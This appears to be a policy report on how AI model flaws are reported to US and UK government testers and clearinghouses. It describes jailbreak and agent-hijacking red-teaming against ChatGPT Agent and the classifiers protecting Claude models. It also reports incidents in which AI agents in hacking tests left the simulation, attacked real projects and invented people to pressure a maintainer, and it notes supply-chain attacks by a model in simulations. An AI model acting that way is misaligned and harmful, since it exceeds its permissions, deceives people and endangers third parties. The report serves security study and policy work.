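An executive order of 2 June 2026 added another route, under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them (Federal Register, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). The order calls for "use" and "nondisclosure" requirements but leaves officials to write them. By August, the administration had finalised voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities, but a White House official gave no immediate details of how the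 government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House also decided not to publish its testing framework (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). Outsiders therefore can't check what the government may do with a flaw it finds during these tests.

The public may also see fewer results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the order. Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter to two White House officials about the reports. Such a pause needn't stop CAISI from privately telling a developer about a flaw, but it would keep the finding from other developers whose models might have the same flaw.

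### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

The best-documented case dates from July 2025 and involves ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, including on websites where the user has logged in. Early access helped CAISI staff learn how the system worked, and they later attacked the released version.

CAISI's staff found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's agent. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have used them to control the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on other websites. At first the vulnerabilities looked useless because the product's other protections blocked them. The staff got past those protections by combining the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, a prompt injection against a system that can take actions. The full attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within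 one business day.

CAISI's team had people who understood both the two software vulnerabilities and the hijacking, and it used ChatGPT Agent itself to help with the search. An outside researcher who knew only about the vulnerabilities might have sent OpenAI a report that made them look harmless, and one who knew only about the hijacking might also have had little to show.

OpenAI wrote that CAISI initially thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes that belief to OpenAI's engineers. CyberScoop was summarising OpenAI's post, so it probably misread it. If CyberScoop's version were right, the case would be a stronger argument for outside testing, because OpenAI would have dismissed a flaw that let attackers take over its users' sessions.

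OpenAI took several weeks that summer to fix ShadowLeak, which was reported through the public bounty. CAISI's direct line to the company may explain part of the difference. But CAISI's attack may also have been quicker to stop because it relied partly on conventional software vulnerabilities, and fixing one vulnerability in a chain can be enough to block the whole attack. Two cases are too few to tell how much the direct line helped.

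### Repeated attacks on safeguards

From May 2025, UK AISI staff repeatedly attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between attacks. The teams met about once a week through the two products' releases in July and August.

UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which OpenAI triaged. Some led to engineering changes in the product, and others to changes in policy enforcement or further training of OpenAI's classifiers. The testers found universal jailbreaks against the monitoring systems, both by hand and with automated attacks, and OpenAI used these to measure and improve its monitors. Because they tested the finished product and not just the model, they also found product settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation.

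By the end, finding a universal jailbreak that evaded the full system took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. An ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. UK AISI's testers could continue because OpenAI had turned off bans for them, so some of their reports described attacks that few outsiders could have developed. Privileged testing finds flaws earlier but makes them harder to rank, because nobody knows how long an attacker without the same help would need.

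Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work by both institutes on the classifiers protecting models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers got past early versions with prompt injections, disguised wording and harmful requests broken into innocent-looking pieces. They also built a system that automatically refines weak jailbreaks into strong ones.

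Anthropic patched the prompt injections. It responded to one universal jailbreak by redesigning its safeguard architecture to address the whole class of attack. Anthropic's staff were in touch with the testers daily during critical phases, which must have made such a large change easier to discuss than it would have been by email through a bounty platform.

OpenAI and Anthropic published these accounts on 12 September 2025, and UK AISI followed with a short post recommending them. All three organisations had reasons to present the work as a success. OpenAI doesn't say how many reports it rejected or how long it took to resolve each report, and Anthropic doesn't separate CAISI's findings from UK AISI's. Even UK AISI's judgement that OpenAI's safeguards became substantially stronger appears in OpenAI's post.

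### What the testers found in 2026

CAISI's most prominent job in 2026 was testing a fix to Anthropic's safeguards. After the Amazon researchers' finding led to the export controls on Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles new ones.

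CAISI's verdict on the old safeguards is awkward for the Commerce Department, its parent, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter that imposed the controls. The administration feared that foreign intelligence services could use the models, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Lutnick has also made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing. A developer that shows CAISI a weakness therefore shows it to the department that can order its model off the market. CAISI's engineers may have had no part in the June decision, but a company's lawyers will still consider that decision before agreeing to the next round of tests.

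In February, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Publishing a method like this can warn developers that have no agreement with the institute, but attackers can read it too. In July, AISI described early lessons from attacking the monitors that AI companies use internally. In September, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people's systems depend on.

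That last finding is harder for a developer to act on than a jailbreak, because a jailbreak report includes an input that the developer can block. A report that a model attacks strangers' software in some fraction of simulations describes a tendency, and reducing it may mean changing how the company trains the model.

### A channel that crosses the Atlantic

UK AISI, a British government body, reports flaws to foreign companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. This is made easier by the companies' agreement to the tests beforehand, so they don't take the reports as accusations, and by the fact that engineers on both sides know one another. The companies also benefit from having experts attack their products before criminals do, and they can usually install a fix on their own servers without involving customers.

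UK AISI can't order an American company to withdraw a model from the American market, while CAISI works for a department that can. This leaves UK AISI with less power to insist on a fix, but it probably also helps, because it may make developers franker with the institute.

Developers elsewhere have no comparable arrangement with these two institutes. The institutes have announced agreements with a handful of large companies, which include no Chinese companies and not Mistral, the French developer that CERT/CC notified about Inception. UK AISI and CAISI can still test open-weight models, because anyone can download them. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and concluded that it trailed leading American models in hacking ability. UK AISI has also compared two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models on hacking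 ability.

Testers can measure how well a model hacks without helping its developer fix it. If they found a serious flaw in Kimi K3, they could write to Moonshot or ask a coordinator to, but they would have no weekly meetings with the company and no unreleased safeguards to test. DeepSeek's reply to CERT/CC in 2025 suggests that little might come of such a letter. Developers in other countries may have their own national institute to turn to, and those institutes do some testing together.

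Even developers that have agreements with government testers may not learn about flaws found in each other's models. UK AISI and CAISI are well placed to notice flaws that affect more than one company's models because they attack models from several companies. But testers who have seen Anthropic's confidential list of vulnerabilities may not be free to tell Google what was on it. None of the 2025 accounts describes the testers telling one developer about a flaw found in another's model.

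### When the tester has to report an incident

In July 2026, UK AISI had to report a problem with its own tests. It had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, asking each to break into a simulated network. To measure the models' full capabilities, it had, as usual, switched off the developers' classifiers for hacking and given the models internet access.

In 10 of the runs, AI agents acted against real people or organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

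Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went wrong in this way, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These counts aren't a reliable comparison of the models because the runs weren't independent: one agent left public messages and usable accounts on GitHub, which later agents picked up. UK AISI had also written some of the tasks incorrectly, so an agent might believe it could succeed only by leaving the simulation. Both the models and the test were at fault, and UK AISI had to report on its own mistakes as well as the companies' products.

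UK AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. Later that day, the institute briefed the authorities, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), according to Out-Law. It told OpenAI on 3 August (OpenAI, 2026), and the incident became public the next day. Before publishing, the institute also told GitHub, which helped remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had dealt with.

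The British authorities thus heard within hours, but OpenAI did not hear for six days. UK AISI needed some of that time to go through 122 runs and work out which model had done what. Still, a two-line warning on 28 July would have taken little effort and been useful. Irregular, a private testing firm, told OpenAI on 29 July about a separate incident in which OpenAI's models had reached a real website during a test. Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July. OpenAI was therefore already looking into similar behaviour without knowing what UK AISI had seen. OpenAI has since promised to set clearer rules on when testers must notify it.

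The details came more slowly than the warning. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In September Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents and still planned to examine those from UK AISI. To address a model's behaviour, a developer needs to see what the model was told and how it reasoned, not just a count of 19 actions. The testing agreements would be a sensible place to promise that material by a fixed date.

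Anthropic then made demands of its testers. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and asked every organisation that runs such tests to keep the model off the internet by default, tell it plainly what it may not touch, check that the task is solvable and watch each run as it happens. UK AISI paused its own riskiest tests and made similar changes with the NCSC's help. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's pause also showed how much the channel depends on goodwill, since a developer can withdraw its unreleased models whenever it loses confidence in the testers.

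### Could a government keep a flaw for itself?

A government that finds a flaw can report it or use it. Intelligence agencies break into foreign computers through vulnerabilities that the vendors don't know about, and they lose that opportunity if they report them. But keeping a flaw secret leaves everyone else who uses the software at risk. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2016 and 2017, and attackers used one of them in the WannaCry worm, which disrupted British hospitals. China's reporting rule raises a similar suspicion that the state uses the flaws reported to it.

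Since 2008–09 the US government has used the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell vendors about vulnerabilities it finds. An agency that finds one notifies the NSA, which acts as the secretariat, and recommends either telling the vendor or restricting the information. The NSA has one business day to notify the other agencies, and any agency with an interest must agree or object within five more business days. If agencies disagree, they have seven business days to reach a consensus before the matter goes to a review board, which meets monthly and can vote. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that found the vulnerability normally tells the vendor, preferably within seven business days.

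A vendor could wait 13 business days for a report even if no one objects. CAISI told OpenAI immediately what it found in ChatGPT Agent, which suggests there was no long review first.

Officials published the rules in 2017, before today's AI agents existed, and wrote them for vulnerable products and systems in general. The rules would easily cover the two software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. Whether they cover a jailbreak depends on whether it counts as a vulnerability, which is disputed. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has a seat on the review board, so it could take part in a decision about an AI flaw. But the June 2026 order doesn't mention the process, even though it has the NSA's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The clearinghouse it creates is for software vulnerabilities. No public US rule clearly requires an agency to tell a developer about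 a jailbreak.

The British intelligence agency GCHQ runs a similar process, which the Investigatory Powers Commissioner has overseen since 2022. The NCSC, which helps UK AISI with security, is part of GCHQ. That connection gives the testers expertise but also puts them close to people who may want to exploit a flaw.

Critics of the American process complain that it gives the NSA special treatment and that non-disclosure agreements can restrict what the government discloses. In AI, an agreement that lets the government use a flaw only to improve the developer's security protects the developer, but one that bars the government from discussing the flaw with anyone else may leave another company's users exposed.

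Nobody has shown that CAISI or UK AISI has withheld a flaw, though one successfully kept secret would leave no public trace. The temptation to withhold also depends on the flaw. A government that already has an unguarded copy of a model gains little from keeping a jailbreak for it secret. It would gain far more from a prompt injection that makes a foreign ministry's AI assistant hand over the ministry's email. On a hosted model, the developer might accidentally remove such a flaw in the next update, so an agency couldn't rely on it for long. In an open-weight model, the flaw lasts as long as people keep running the old copy, and the testers have usually made no promise to the model's developer.

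## How companies share flaws with the US government voluntarily

Only a few large developers have testing agreements with CAISI. Many other companies find flaws in their own or a supplier's AI systems and can choose to report them to the US government. Early reports let officials warn the hospitals, banks and agencies that use the same system. The reporting company gains less and may worry about what else the government will do with the information.

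### What a company risks

Suppose a company that sells an AI assistant to hospitals discovers a prompt injection that makes the assistant reveal patients' records. The company describes the flaw in a letter to a federal agency and admits that a fix will take two months. If attackers use the flaw before then, patients may sue and cite the letter as proof that the company knew about it. A journalist or competitor could ask for the letter under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request federal records. The agency could also pass the letter to the officials who enforce health privacy rules. If the letter repeats advice from the company's lawyers, a court may decide that the company can no longer keep that advice confidential.

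Shane Barney, a former federal security chief quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, cites SolarWinds as a warning. Russian spies used that company's software to get into its customers' networks, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission later sued SolarWinds and its security chief over what they had told investors. The commission dropped the case after two years of litigation.

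The main protection for companies is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 ("the 2015 sharing law"). It covers companies that share "cyber threat indicators", meaning information about how attacks work, or "defensive measures" against them. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) lists protections against lawsuits, public-records requests, antitrust claims and the loss of legal privilege. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, adds protection from regulatory enforcement to that list.

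| Risk | What the law does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Blocks suits over the act of sharing | Customers can still sue over the flaw and the harm it caused |
| Public-records requests | Exempts the shared information | The information may still leak |
| Regulators | Stops them using it against a company's lawful activities | They can use it to write general cybersecurity rules, or learn the same facts elsewhere |
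| Loss of legal privilege | Lets the company keep its privilege | The company must still meet the law's conditions |
| Antitrust claims | Exempts exchanges of threat information between companies | Price-fixing and similar agreements stay illegal |

The protection from lawsuits would stop someone from suing the company for writing to the agency, but it would not stop the patients from suing over their records. The antitrust exemption is more useful, and is another reason to think developers exaggerate the legal danger of warning one another about a flaw.

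These protections come with conditions. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat, so the hospital supplier could not send its logs without checking them first. To be protected from lawsuits, the company generally has to use a process run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, so a phone call to a cabinet secretary probably wouldn't qualify. K&L Gates also recommends considering a separate DHS programme, Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, which shields approved submissions from public-records requests and regulatory use.

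The law does little to protect independent finders from prosecution for the testing itself. Since May 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to bring computer-fraud charges over good-faith security research. But K&L Gates warns that the policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or civil plaintiffs, and that any administration can change it.

### Does an AI flaw count as protected information?

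The 2015 sharing law protects information needed to describe a "security vulnerability". The law defines one as any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. Security controls are measures that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an information system. The deserialization bugs in PyTorch Lightning would plainly count. So would the hospital assistant's prompt injection, since it exposes confidential records.

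The law may not cover jailbreaks. Developers train models to refuse questions about nerve agents in order to protect the public, not their own computers, so a court might decide that this training isn't a security control. The law's definition of a threat also excludes actions that only violate a consumer product's terms of service, and some jailbreaks do little else. A jailbreak that makes a model help with hacking is more likely to be covered, because the resulting attacks would harm information systems.

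Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, thinks there is a good argument that the law's existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. But he told Roll Call that the law would benefit from an update covering, for example, the unauthorised distillation of models. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Daniel wants Congress to renew the law unchanged for a few years and revise it during that time. That seems sensible, but until the law is revised, a lawyer deciding whether to release a jailbreak report would have to rely on an argument that the existing definitions cover it.

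### A law that keeps expiring

Congress set the 2015 sharing law to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. It has since renewed the law several times for short periods, with brief lapses in between. One extension was due to end on 30 September 2026, but on 1 September a stopgap funding package moved the date to 11 December, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

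In November, a coalition of 35 industry groups pressed Congress to renew the protections (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). The groups, which include banks and utilities, want lawmakers to use the annual defence bill to extend them through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). On 8 December, three days before the deadline, House members instead introduced another stopgap, which would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and extend the law again, but Congress still had to pass it (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

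Few people in Congress oppose the law's main provisions, and the House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously for a long-term renewal in 2025. The obstacle is Rand Paul, who chairs the equivalent Senate committee and wants to add an amendment forbidding the government to pressure social media companies over what their users say. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the law with CISA, an agency with the same initials that Paul blames for such pressure in the past. Democrats take control of the Senate next year, and Matishak expects Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored one of Peters' renewal bills, to lead the committee.

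The effect on sharing so far seems modest. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", but that the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. Such discouragement could matter more in AI than in banking, because banks have shared warnings for decades and already have the staff and habits for it, while many AI companies would have to develop both.

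Short extensions also cause problems for embargoes, because the law can expire before an embargo ends. CERT/CC's 2025 case on the two jailbreaks lasted 50 days from the first notices to publication. If a similar case had opened on 1 November 2026, the law's expiry date would have fallen before publication. Information shared before a lapse keeps its protection, but the law covers an update sent during a lapse only if Congress backdates the renewal. One of Peters' bills would have done that for the 2025 lapse.

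### CISA's playbook for AI flaws

In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook. The playbook is meant to help members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with companies and other agencies, including some abroad, voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities "associated with AI systems". It also covers the legal protections for sharing this information and what CISA does with a report after receiving it.

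This channel invites reports of AI flaws more clearly than any other federal channel open to companies in general. The hospital supplier could use it without arguing that its assistant is a kind of software. But the playbook is only useful if CISA has employees to act on the reports, and the agency has lost many of those employees. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive in August 2026 that the Trump administration had hollowed out CISA, ended an important collaboration mechanism and frozen many partnerships with infrastructure operators.

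### An AI centre still under discussion

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) lets companies in one sector, such as water or finance, exchange security warnings with each other and the government. In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan called for DHS, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director to set up an AI-ISAC. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector, and Cybersecurity Dive expected it to handle vulnerabilities in AI models as well as AI-written phishing and malware.

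By February 2026 the centre existed only as a draft memo. Nick Andersen, then a senior official at CISA and later its acting director, called the memo "pre-decisional" and said he knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Officials were still choosing between several options and wanted to avoid duplicating the work of private groups. They have apparently not announced a launch since.

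The IT-ISAC, the existing centre for technology companies, thinks a new one for AI is unnecessary. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up a separate ISAC for phishing or malware. The government can already send any intelligence about AI threats to existing ISACs, which know their own sectors and share information with one another. The IT-ISAC has an interest in this conclusion because it would lose some of its role to a new centre.

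The argument is convincing for attacks that use AI. A water company needs to know that someone is sending it better phishing emails, and its own ISAC can tell it. But the argument hardly applies to flaws in AI models. The people who can fix a jailbreak work for a small number of developers, and a water company's ISAC has no particular way to reach them. The Frontier Model Forum already connects six large developers, so an AI-ISAC would be most useful if it included developers outside the Forum and the companies that build products on their models. Officials would also have to decide whether to admit foreign developers such as Mistral, whose models also had the Inception flaw.

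### ANCHOR-CI

From 2006 to early 2025, government and industry used the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) for exchanges that required discussion more than a form. DHS then dissolved CIPAC and, 15 months later, set up a replacement called the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI).

The replacement for the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) lacks its legal protections. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* explains that CIPAC let executives discuss incidents in a group with less fear of antitrust or regulatory trouble. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's security chief, wants the government to fix this because companies relied on those protections to speak candidly about vulnerabilities.

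The 2015 sharing law can fill only part of the gap. It would cover a hospital executive who describes a particular prompt injection at a meeting, if the hospital met the law's conditions. It probably wouldn't cover the executive's admission that the hospital doesn't know which of its suppliers use the affected model, though that might be what officials most need to hear.

ANCHOR-CI may have an advantage over CIPAC for AI, because it could include a working group on AI flaws. While ANCHOR-CI was still in preparation, Andersen said that it would allow working groups on single topics, such as undersea cables, and that CIPAC had never explicitly focused on cybersecurity.

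### Gold Eagle

The newest and largest channel is Gold Eagle, which the White House (2026) launched on 14 July. Its legal basis is section 2(d) of President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and infrastructure operators, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and CISA. Participation is voluntary. The order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

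Under the order, the clearinghouse should find and confirm software vulnerabilities, decide which matter most, help distribute the patches, and coordinate scanning so that several organisations don't waste effort searching the same program. An official said at the launch that engineers from government and industry would triage and fix the vulnerabilities together, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

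The Treasury hosts Gold Eagle, and CISA and the Defense Department help run it. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that officials at the launch did not name the agency in charge of daily operations or explain how they would protect sensitive data. According to Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), it is also unclear how long findings would stay private among the participants, whether a software company that learned of a flaw through Gold Eagle could tell its own customers, and whether anyone would promise to fix flaws or install the fixes.

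McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* reports that Gold Eagle was not open to the public in August. Organisations could apply to take part by emailing DHS. WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing centre, had already joined and planned to pass useful information to its members, according to its *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*.

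### How a report gets into Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle relies on VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate cases that involve many vendors. The White House called VINCE the clearinghouse's intake, but according to K&L Gates, participants first send AI-generated reports in bulk to a new Gold Eagle platform, where software removes duplicates and ranks the rest. Selected reports then go to VINCE, where coordinators contact the vendors. CISA's guidance, which Wiley Rein quotes, supports K&L Gates's account, since it says people making "traditional" reports should keep going straight to VINCE.

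K&L Gates doubted that a report sent through VINCE would count as sharing with the federal government under the 2015 law, because Carnegie Mellon University ran the platform. The university's Software Engineering Institute, CERT/CC's parent, has a special legal status meant to ensure that it can be trusted with companies' secrets. It must act independently and generally may not compete with private firms, but it must also fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor, the Defense Department.

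This changed on 17 September, when CISA launched its own replacement, VINCE-NT. The agency hosts and manages the new system, and planned to move active cases to it within weeks, according to French (2026), in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. A company now has a stronger argument that it is sharing with the government and that the 2015 law therefore protects it. But DeepSeek or Mistral may be less willing to discuss an unfixed flaw on a US security agency's platform than on a university's.

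VINCE-NT also records each vendor's status in a more specific format, closer to CVE's. This could make its notices more informative than CERT/CC's note about the two jailbreaks, but only if the vendors respond.

### Does Gold Eagle accept flaws in AI models?

The administration built the Gold Eagle clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds in software, and the order refers throughout to "software vulnerabilities". CISA uses "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting" to mean reports that people produce with the help of AI, whatever product the flaw is in. The Congressional Research Service describes the clearinghouse more broadly than the order does, as a place for information on "AI-related vulnerabilities and threats".

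No published rule expressly admits flaws in AI models to Gold Eagle or excludes them, so their eligibility has to be inferred from the related CISA program and reporting tool. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, which handles the selected reports, covers ordinary information technology, industrial control systems, connected devices and medical devices. CISA describes VINCE-NT as a tool for vulnerabilities that may receive a CVE number. On that basis, an AI-discovered bug in PyTorch Lightning belongs in Gold Eagle. A prompt injection that steals data probably does too, since one such flaw, EchoLeak, has a CVE number.

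A jailbreak is unlikely to fit the Gold Eagle platform. Even if the platform accepted one, its software would try to match the report to a component and a version, and the jailbreak might have neither. The finder would do better to send it directly to VINCE-NT. CERT/CC accepted two jailbreaks in 2025, but it is less certain that CISA would do the same because the new system focuses on CVE numbers.

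Gold Eagle still affects people who report AI flaws, because they depend on the same coordinators. If AI tools send those coordinators thousands of reports about ordinary software, the coordinators have less time for a report about a jailbreak that works on eight chatbots.

### The arguments over Gold Eagle

Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and co-wrote the ISO standards on disclosure, is among the clearinghouse's best-informed critics. One of her objections is that the Treasury is in charge. She told Cybersecurity Dive that coordination depends on trust, which researchers and vendors have built with CERT/CC and CISA over decades, and that the Treasury has neither the relationships nor the mission. One explanation for the choice is that large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos model, and the Treasury knows the banks. That is a reason to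 involve the Treasury, but it hardly justifies putting the department in charge of flaws in hospital equipment.

Moussouris also worries that a thief could steal unfixed flaws from one database instead of breaking into a thousand companies. The danger is greatest for flaws that vendors are slow to fix, because those flaws stay in the database longest. The Congressional Research Service warns of the same danger to sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems. Officials said in July that they were still working out how to distribute vulnerabilities to participants without leaks.

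Finders have little reason to go to Gold Eagle first. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard points out that someone who finds a flaw in a program will usually tell its maintainers. He sees Gold Eagle as somewhere to go when a flaw needs national coordination. Since finders can bypass the clearinghouse, it can prevent duplicate scans of the same code only among its own participants. Gold Eagle also gives finders yet another place to report, because Chainguard, the Linux Foundation, and IBM with Red Hat have all launched coordination projects. Because his company has its own project, Lorenc has an interest in how much of this work the government takes on.

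Stamos goes further and thinks the government doesn't need to step in at all. He says that if it wants to help, it should restaff CISA, the agency Congress gave this role.

The best argument for Gold Eagle is that the government knows things that no vendor does. For example, intelligence agencies may know that a foreign military is preparing to attack water systems, and the clearinghouse could then tell vendors which flaws to fix first and operators which fixes to install first. Lorenc considers this an important role for government. Bob Costello, formerly CISA's chief information officer, thinks small utilities and local governments would gain most because they can't find many flaws themselves. Moussouris herself sees value in a clearinghouse that confirms reports, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected, if the government runs it well.

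The same reasoning would apply to AI flaws. Officials who know that a foreign group is using a particular jailbreak could help developers decide how urgently to deal with it. Gold Eagle includes the right agencies to share this information, but its stated tasks don't include doing so.

### Is reporting or repair the bottleneck?

A clearinghouse that collects more reports helps only if someone can act on them. Anthropic publishes a running count of flaws its models have found in other people's software. In July 2026, according to Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, maintainers had patched 97 of nearly 1,600 valid flaws reported to them, or about 6%. By November, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported but not marked as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine, which put the share fixed at about 4%. Maintainers had fixed 120 more flaws, while the number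 waiting had roughly tripled.

These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat. Maintainers have had little time to fix the newest flaws, and they may fix others without telling Anthropic. Moussouris also complained that the dashboard was out of date. But none of this is likely to explain a gap this large, and repair is clearly the bottleneck for ordinary software. The delay is dangerous, since the security firm Mandiant estimated in March that attackers first exploit a flaw an average of seven days before its patch arrives.

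Nobody publishes similar figures for flaws in AI models, but individual cases suggest that developers can fix them quickly. OpenAI, which employs its own engineers instead of depending on volunteers, fixed ChatGPT Agent within one business day. Often, however, other developers never hear about a flaw, or nobody outside the company can tell whether it has fixed the flaw. More reporting would therefore help more with AI models than with open-source software. Jailbreaks may be an exception, since even a diligent developer can often only make them rarer.

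### How much CISA and CERT/CC can handle

Moussouris says CERT/CC doesn't have the funding for enough analysts to handle a programme of Gold Eagle's size, and Cybersecurity Dive warns that reports could wait for weeks or months. A coordinator that receives slightly more reports than it can handle will soon fall far behind. In a hypothetical case where analysts can handle 50 reports a week and 60 arrive, 520 are waiting after a year, and a new report will wait more than ten weeks if they are handled in order.

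The usual remedy for a backlog of reports is to handle the urgent ones first. CERT/CC and CISA share a method for this, called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. Analysts answer questions such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and how much harm it could do, then use the answers to decide how quickly to act. This may suit AI flaws better than calculating a CVSS score, because analysts can consider a jailbreak's danger to the public without having to treat it as damage to a computer. But priorities also depend on the user. Moussouris argues that a central office can't set one patching order that is right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency.

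CISA is cutting back on some of its routine output. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach* that the agency ended its weekly summaries of new vulnerabilities in September to focus on helping companies decide which ones matter. A month later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who had helped oversee CISA's work on software flaws, was about to leave. Daniel has noticed fewer alerts from CISA and attributes this to lower federal staffing and spending on cybersecurity.

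Dropping a weekly list that few people could read in full is reasonable. Losing experienced people is more serious, particularly for AI flaws, because VINCE-NT can automate the publication of advisories, but someone still has to persuade a developer that a jailbreak of its model is worth discussing.

### Did a reported flaw trigger the June 2026 order?

On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Ten days earlier, the executive order that created the clearinghouse had stated that its provisions on frontier models did not authorise compulsory licensing. The Record describes the administration's reason for acting against Anthropic only as "security worries".

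The reported jailbreak was very probably the immediate trigger for the order. The order came a day after Amazon's chief executive mentioned the jailbreak to officials, and officials lifted the controls after Anthropic blocked the technique.

But the flaw can't be the whole explanation, because the government left GPT-5.5 on the market even though Anthropic said that model would do the same task without a jailbreak. The report seems to have prompted a decision that also depended on officials' distrust of the company and their fear of foreign spies.

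The report also did not go through any of the channels meant for such information. A coordinator would have asked for the details in writing, tried to reproduce the jailbreak and tested it on other companies' models. These steps might have shown officials how narrow the jailbreak was before they acted.

The 2015 sharing law limits the use of shared information for regulation, and that limit protects the lawful activities of any company, not only the one that sent the information. If Amazon had reported the jailbreak through the DHS process, and if the jailbreak had counted as a cyber threat indicator, Anthropic could have argued that the law barred the government from basing the order on it. Officials might have replied that the limit does not cover export controls imposed for national security, a question no court has decided.

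### Did the order make reporting less attractive?

There are no figures on whether companies have reported fewer flaws since June. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the suspension might affect companies' compliance with the voluntary arrangements. Large developers have kept cooperating. Anthropic promised the government access to its frontier models before release, and SC Media expected the company to join Gold Eagle. But Anthropic made that promise while it was getting its models back on the market, so the promise isn't strong evidence that it trusts the government more.

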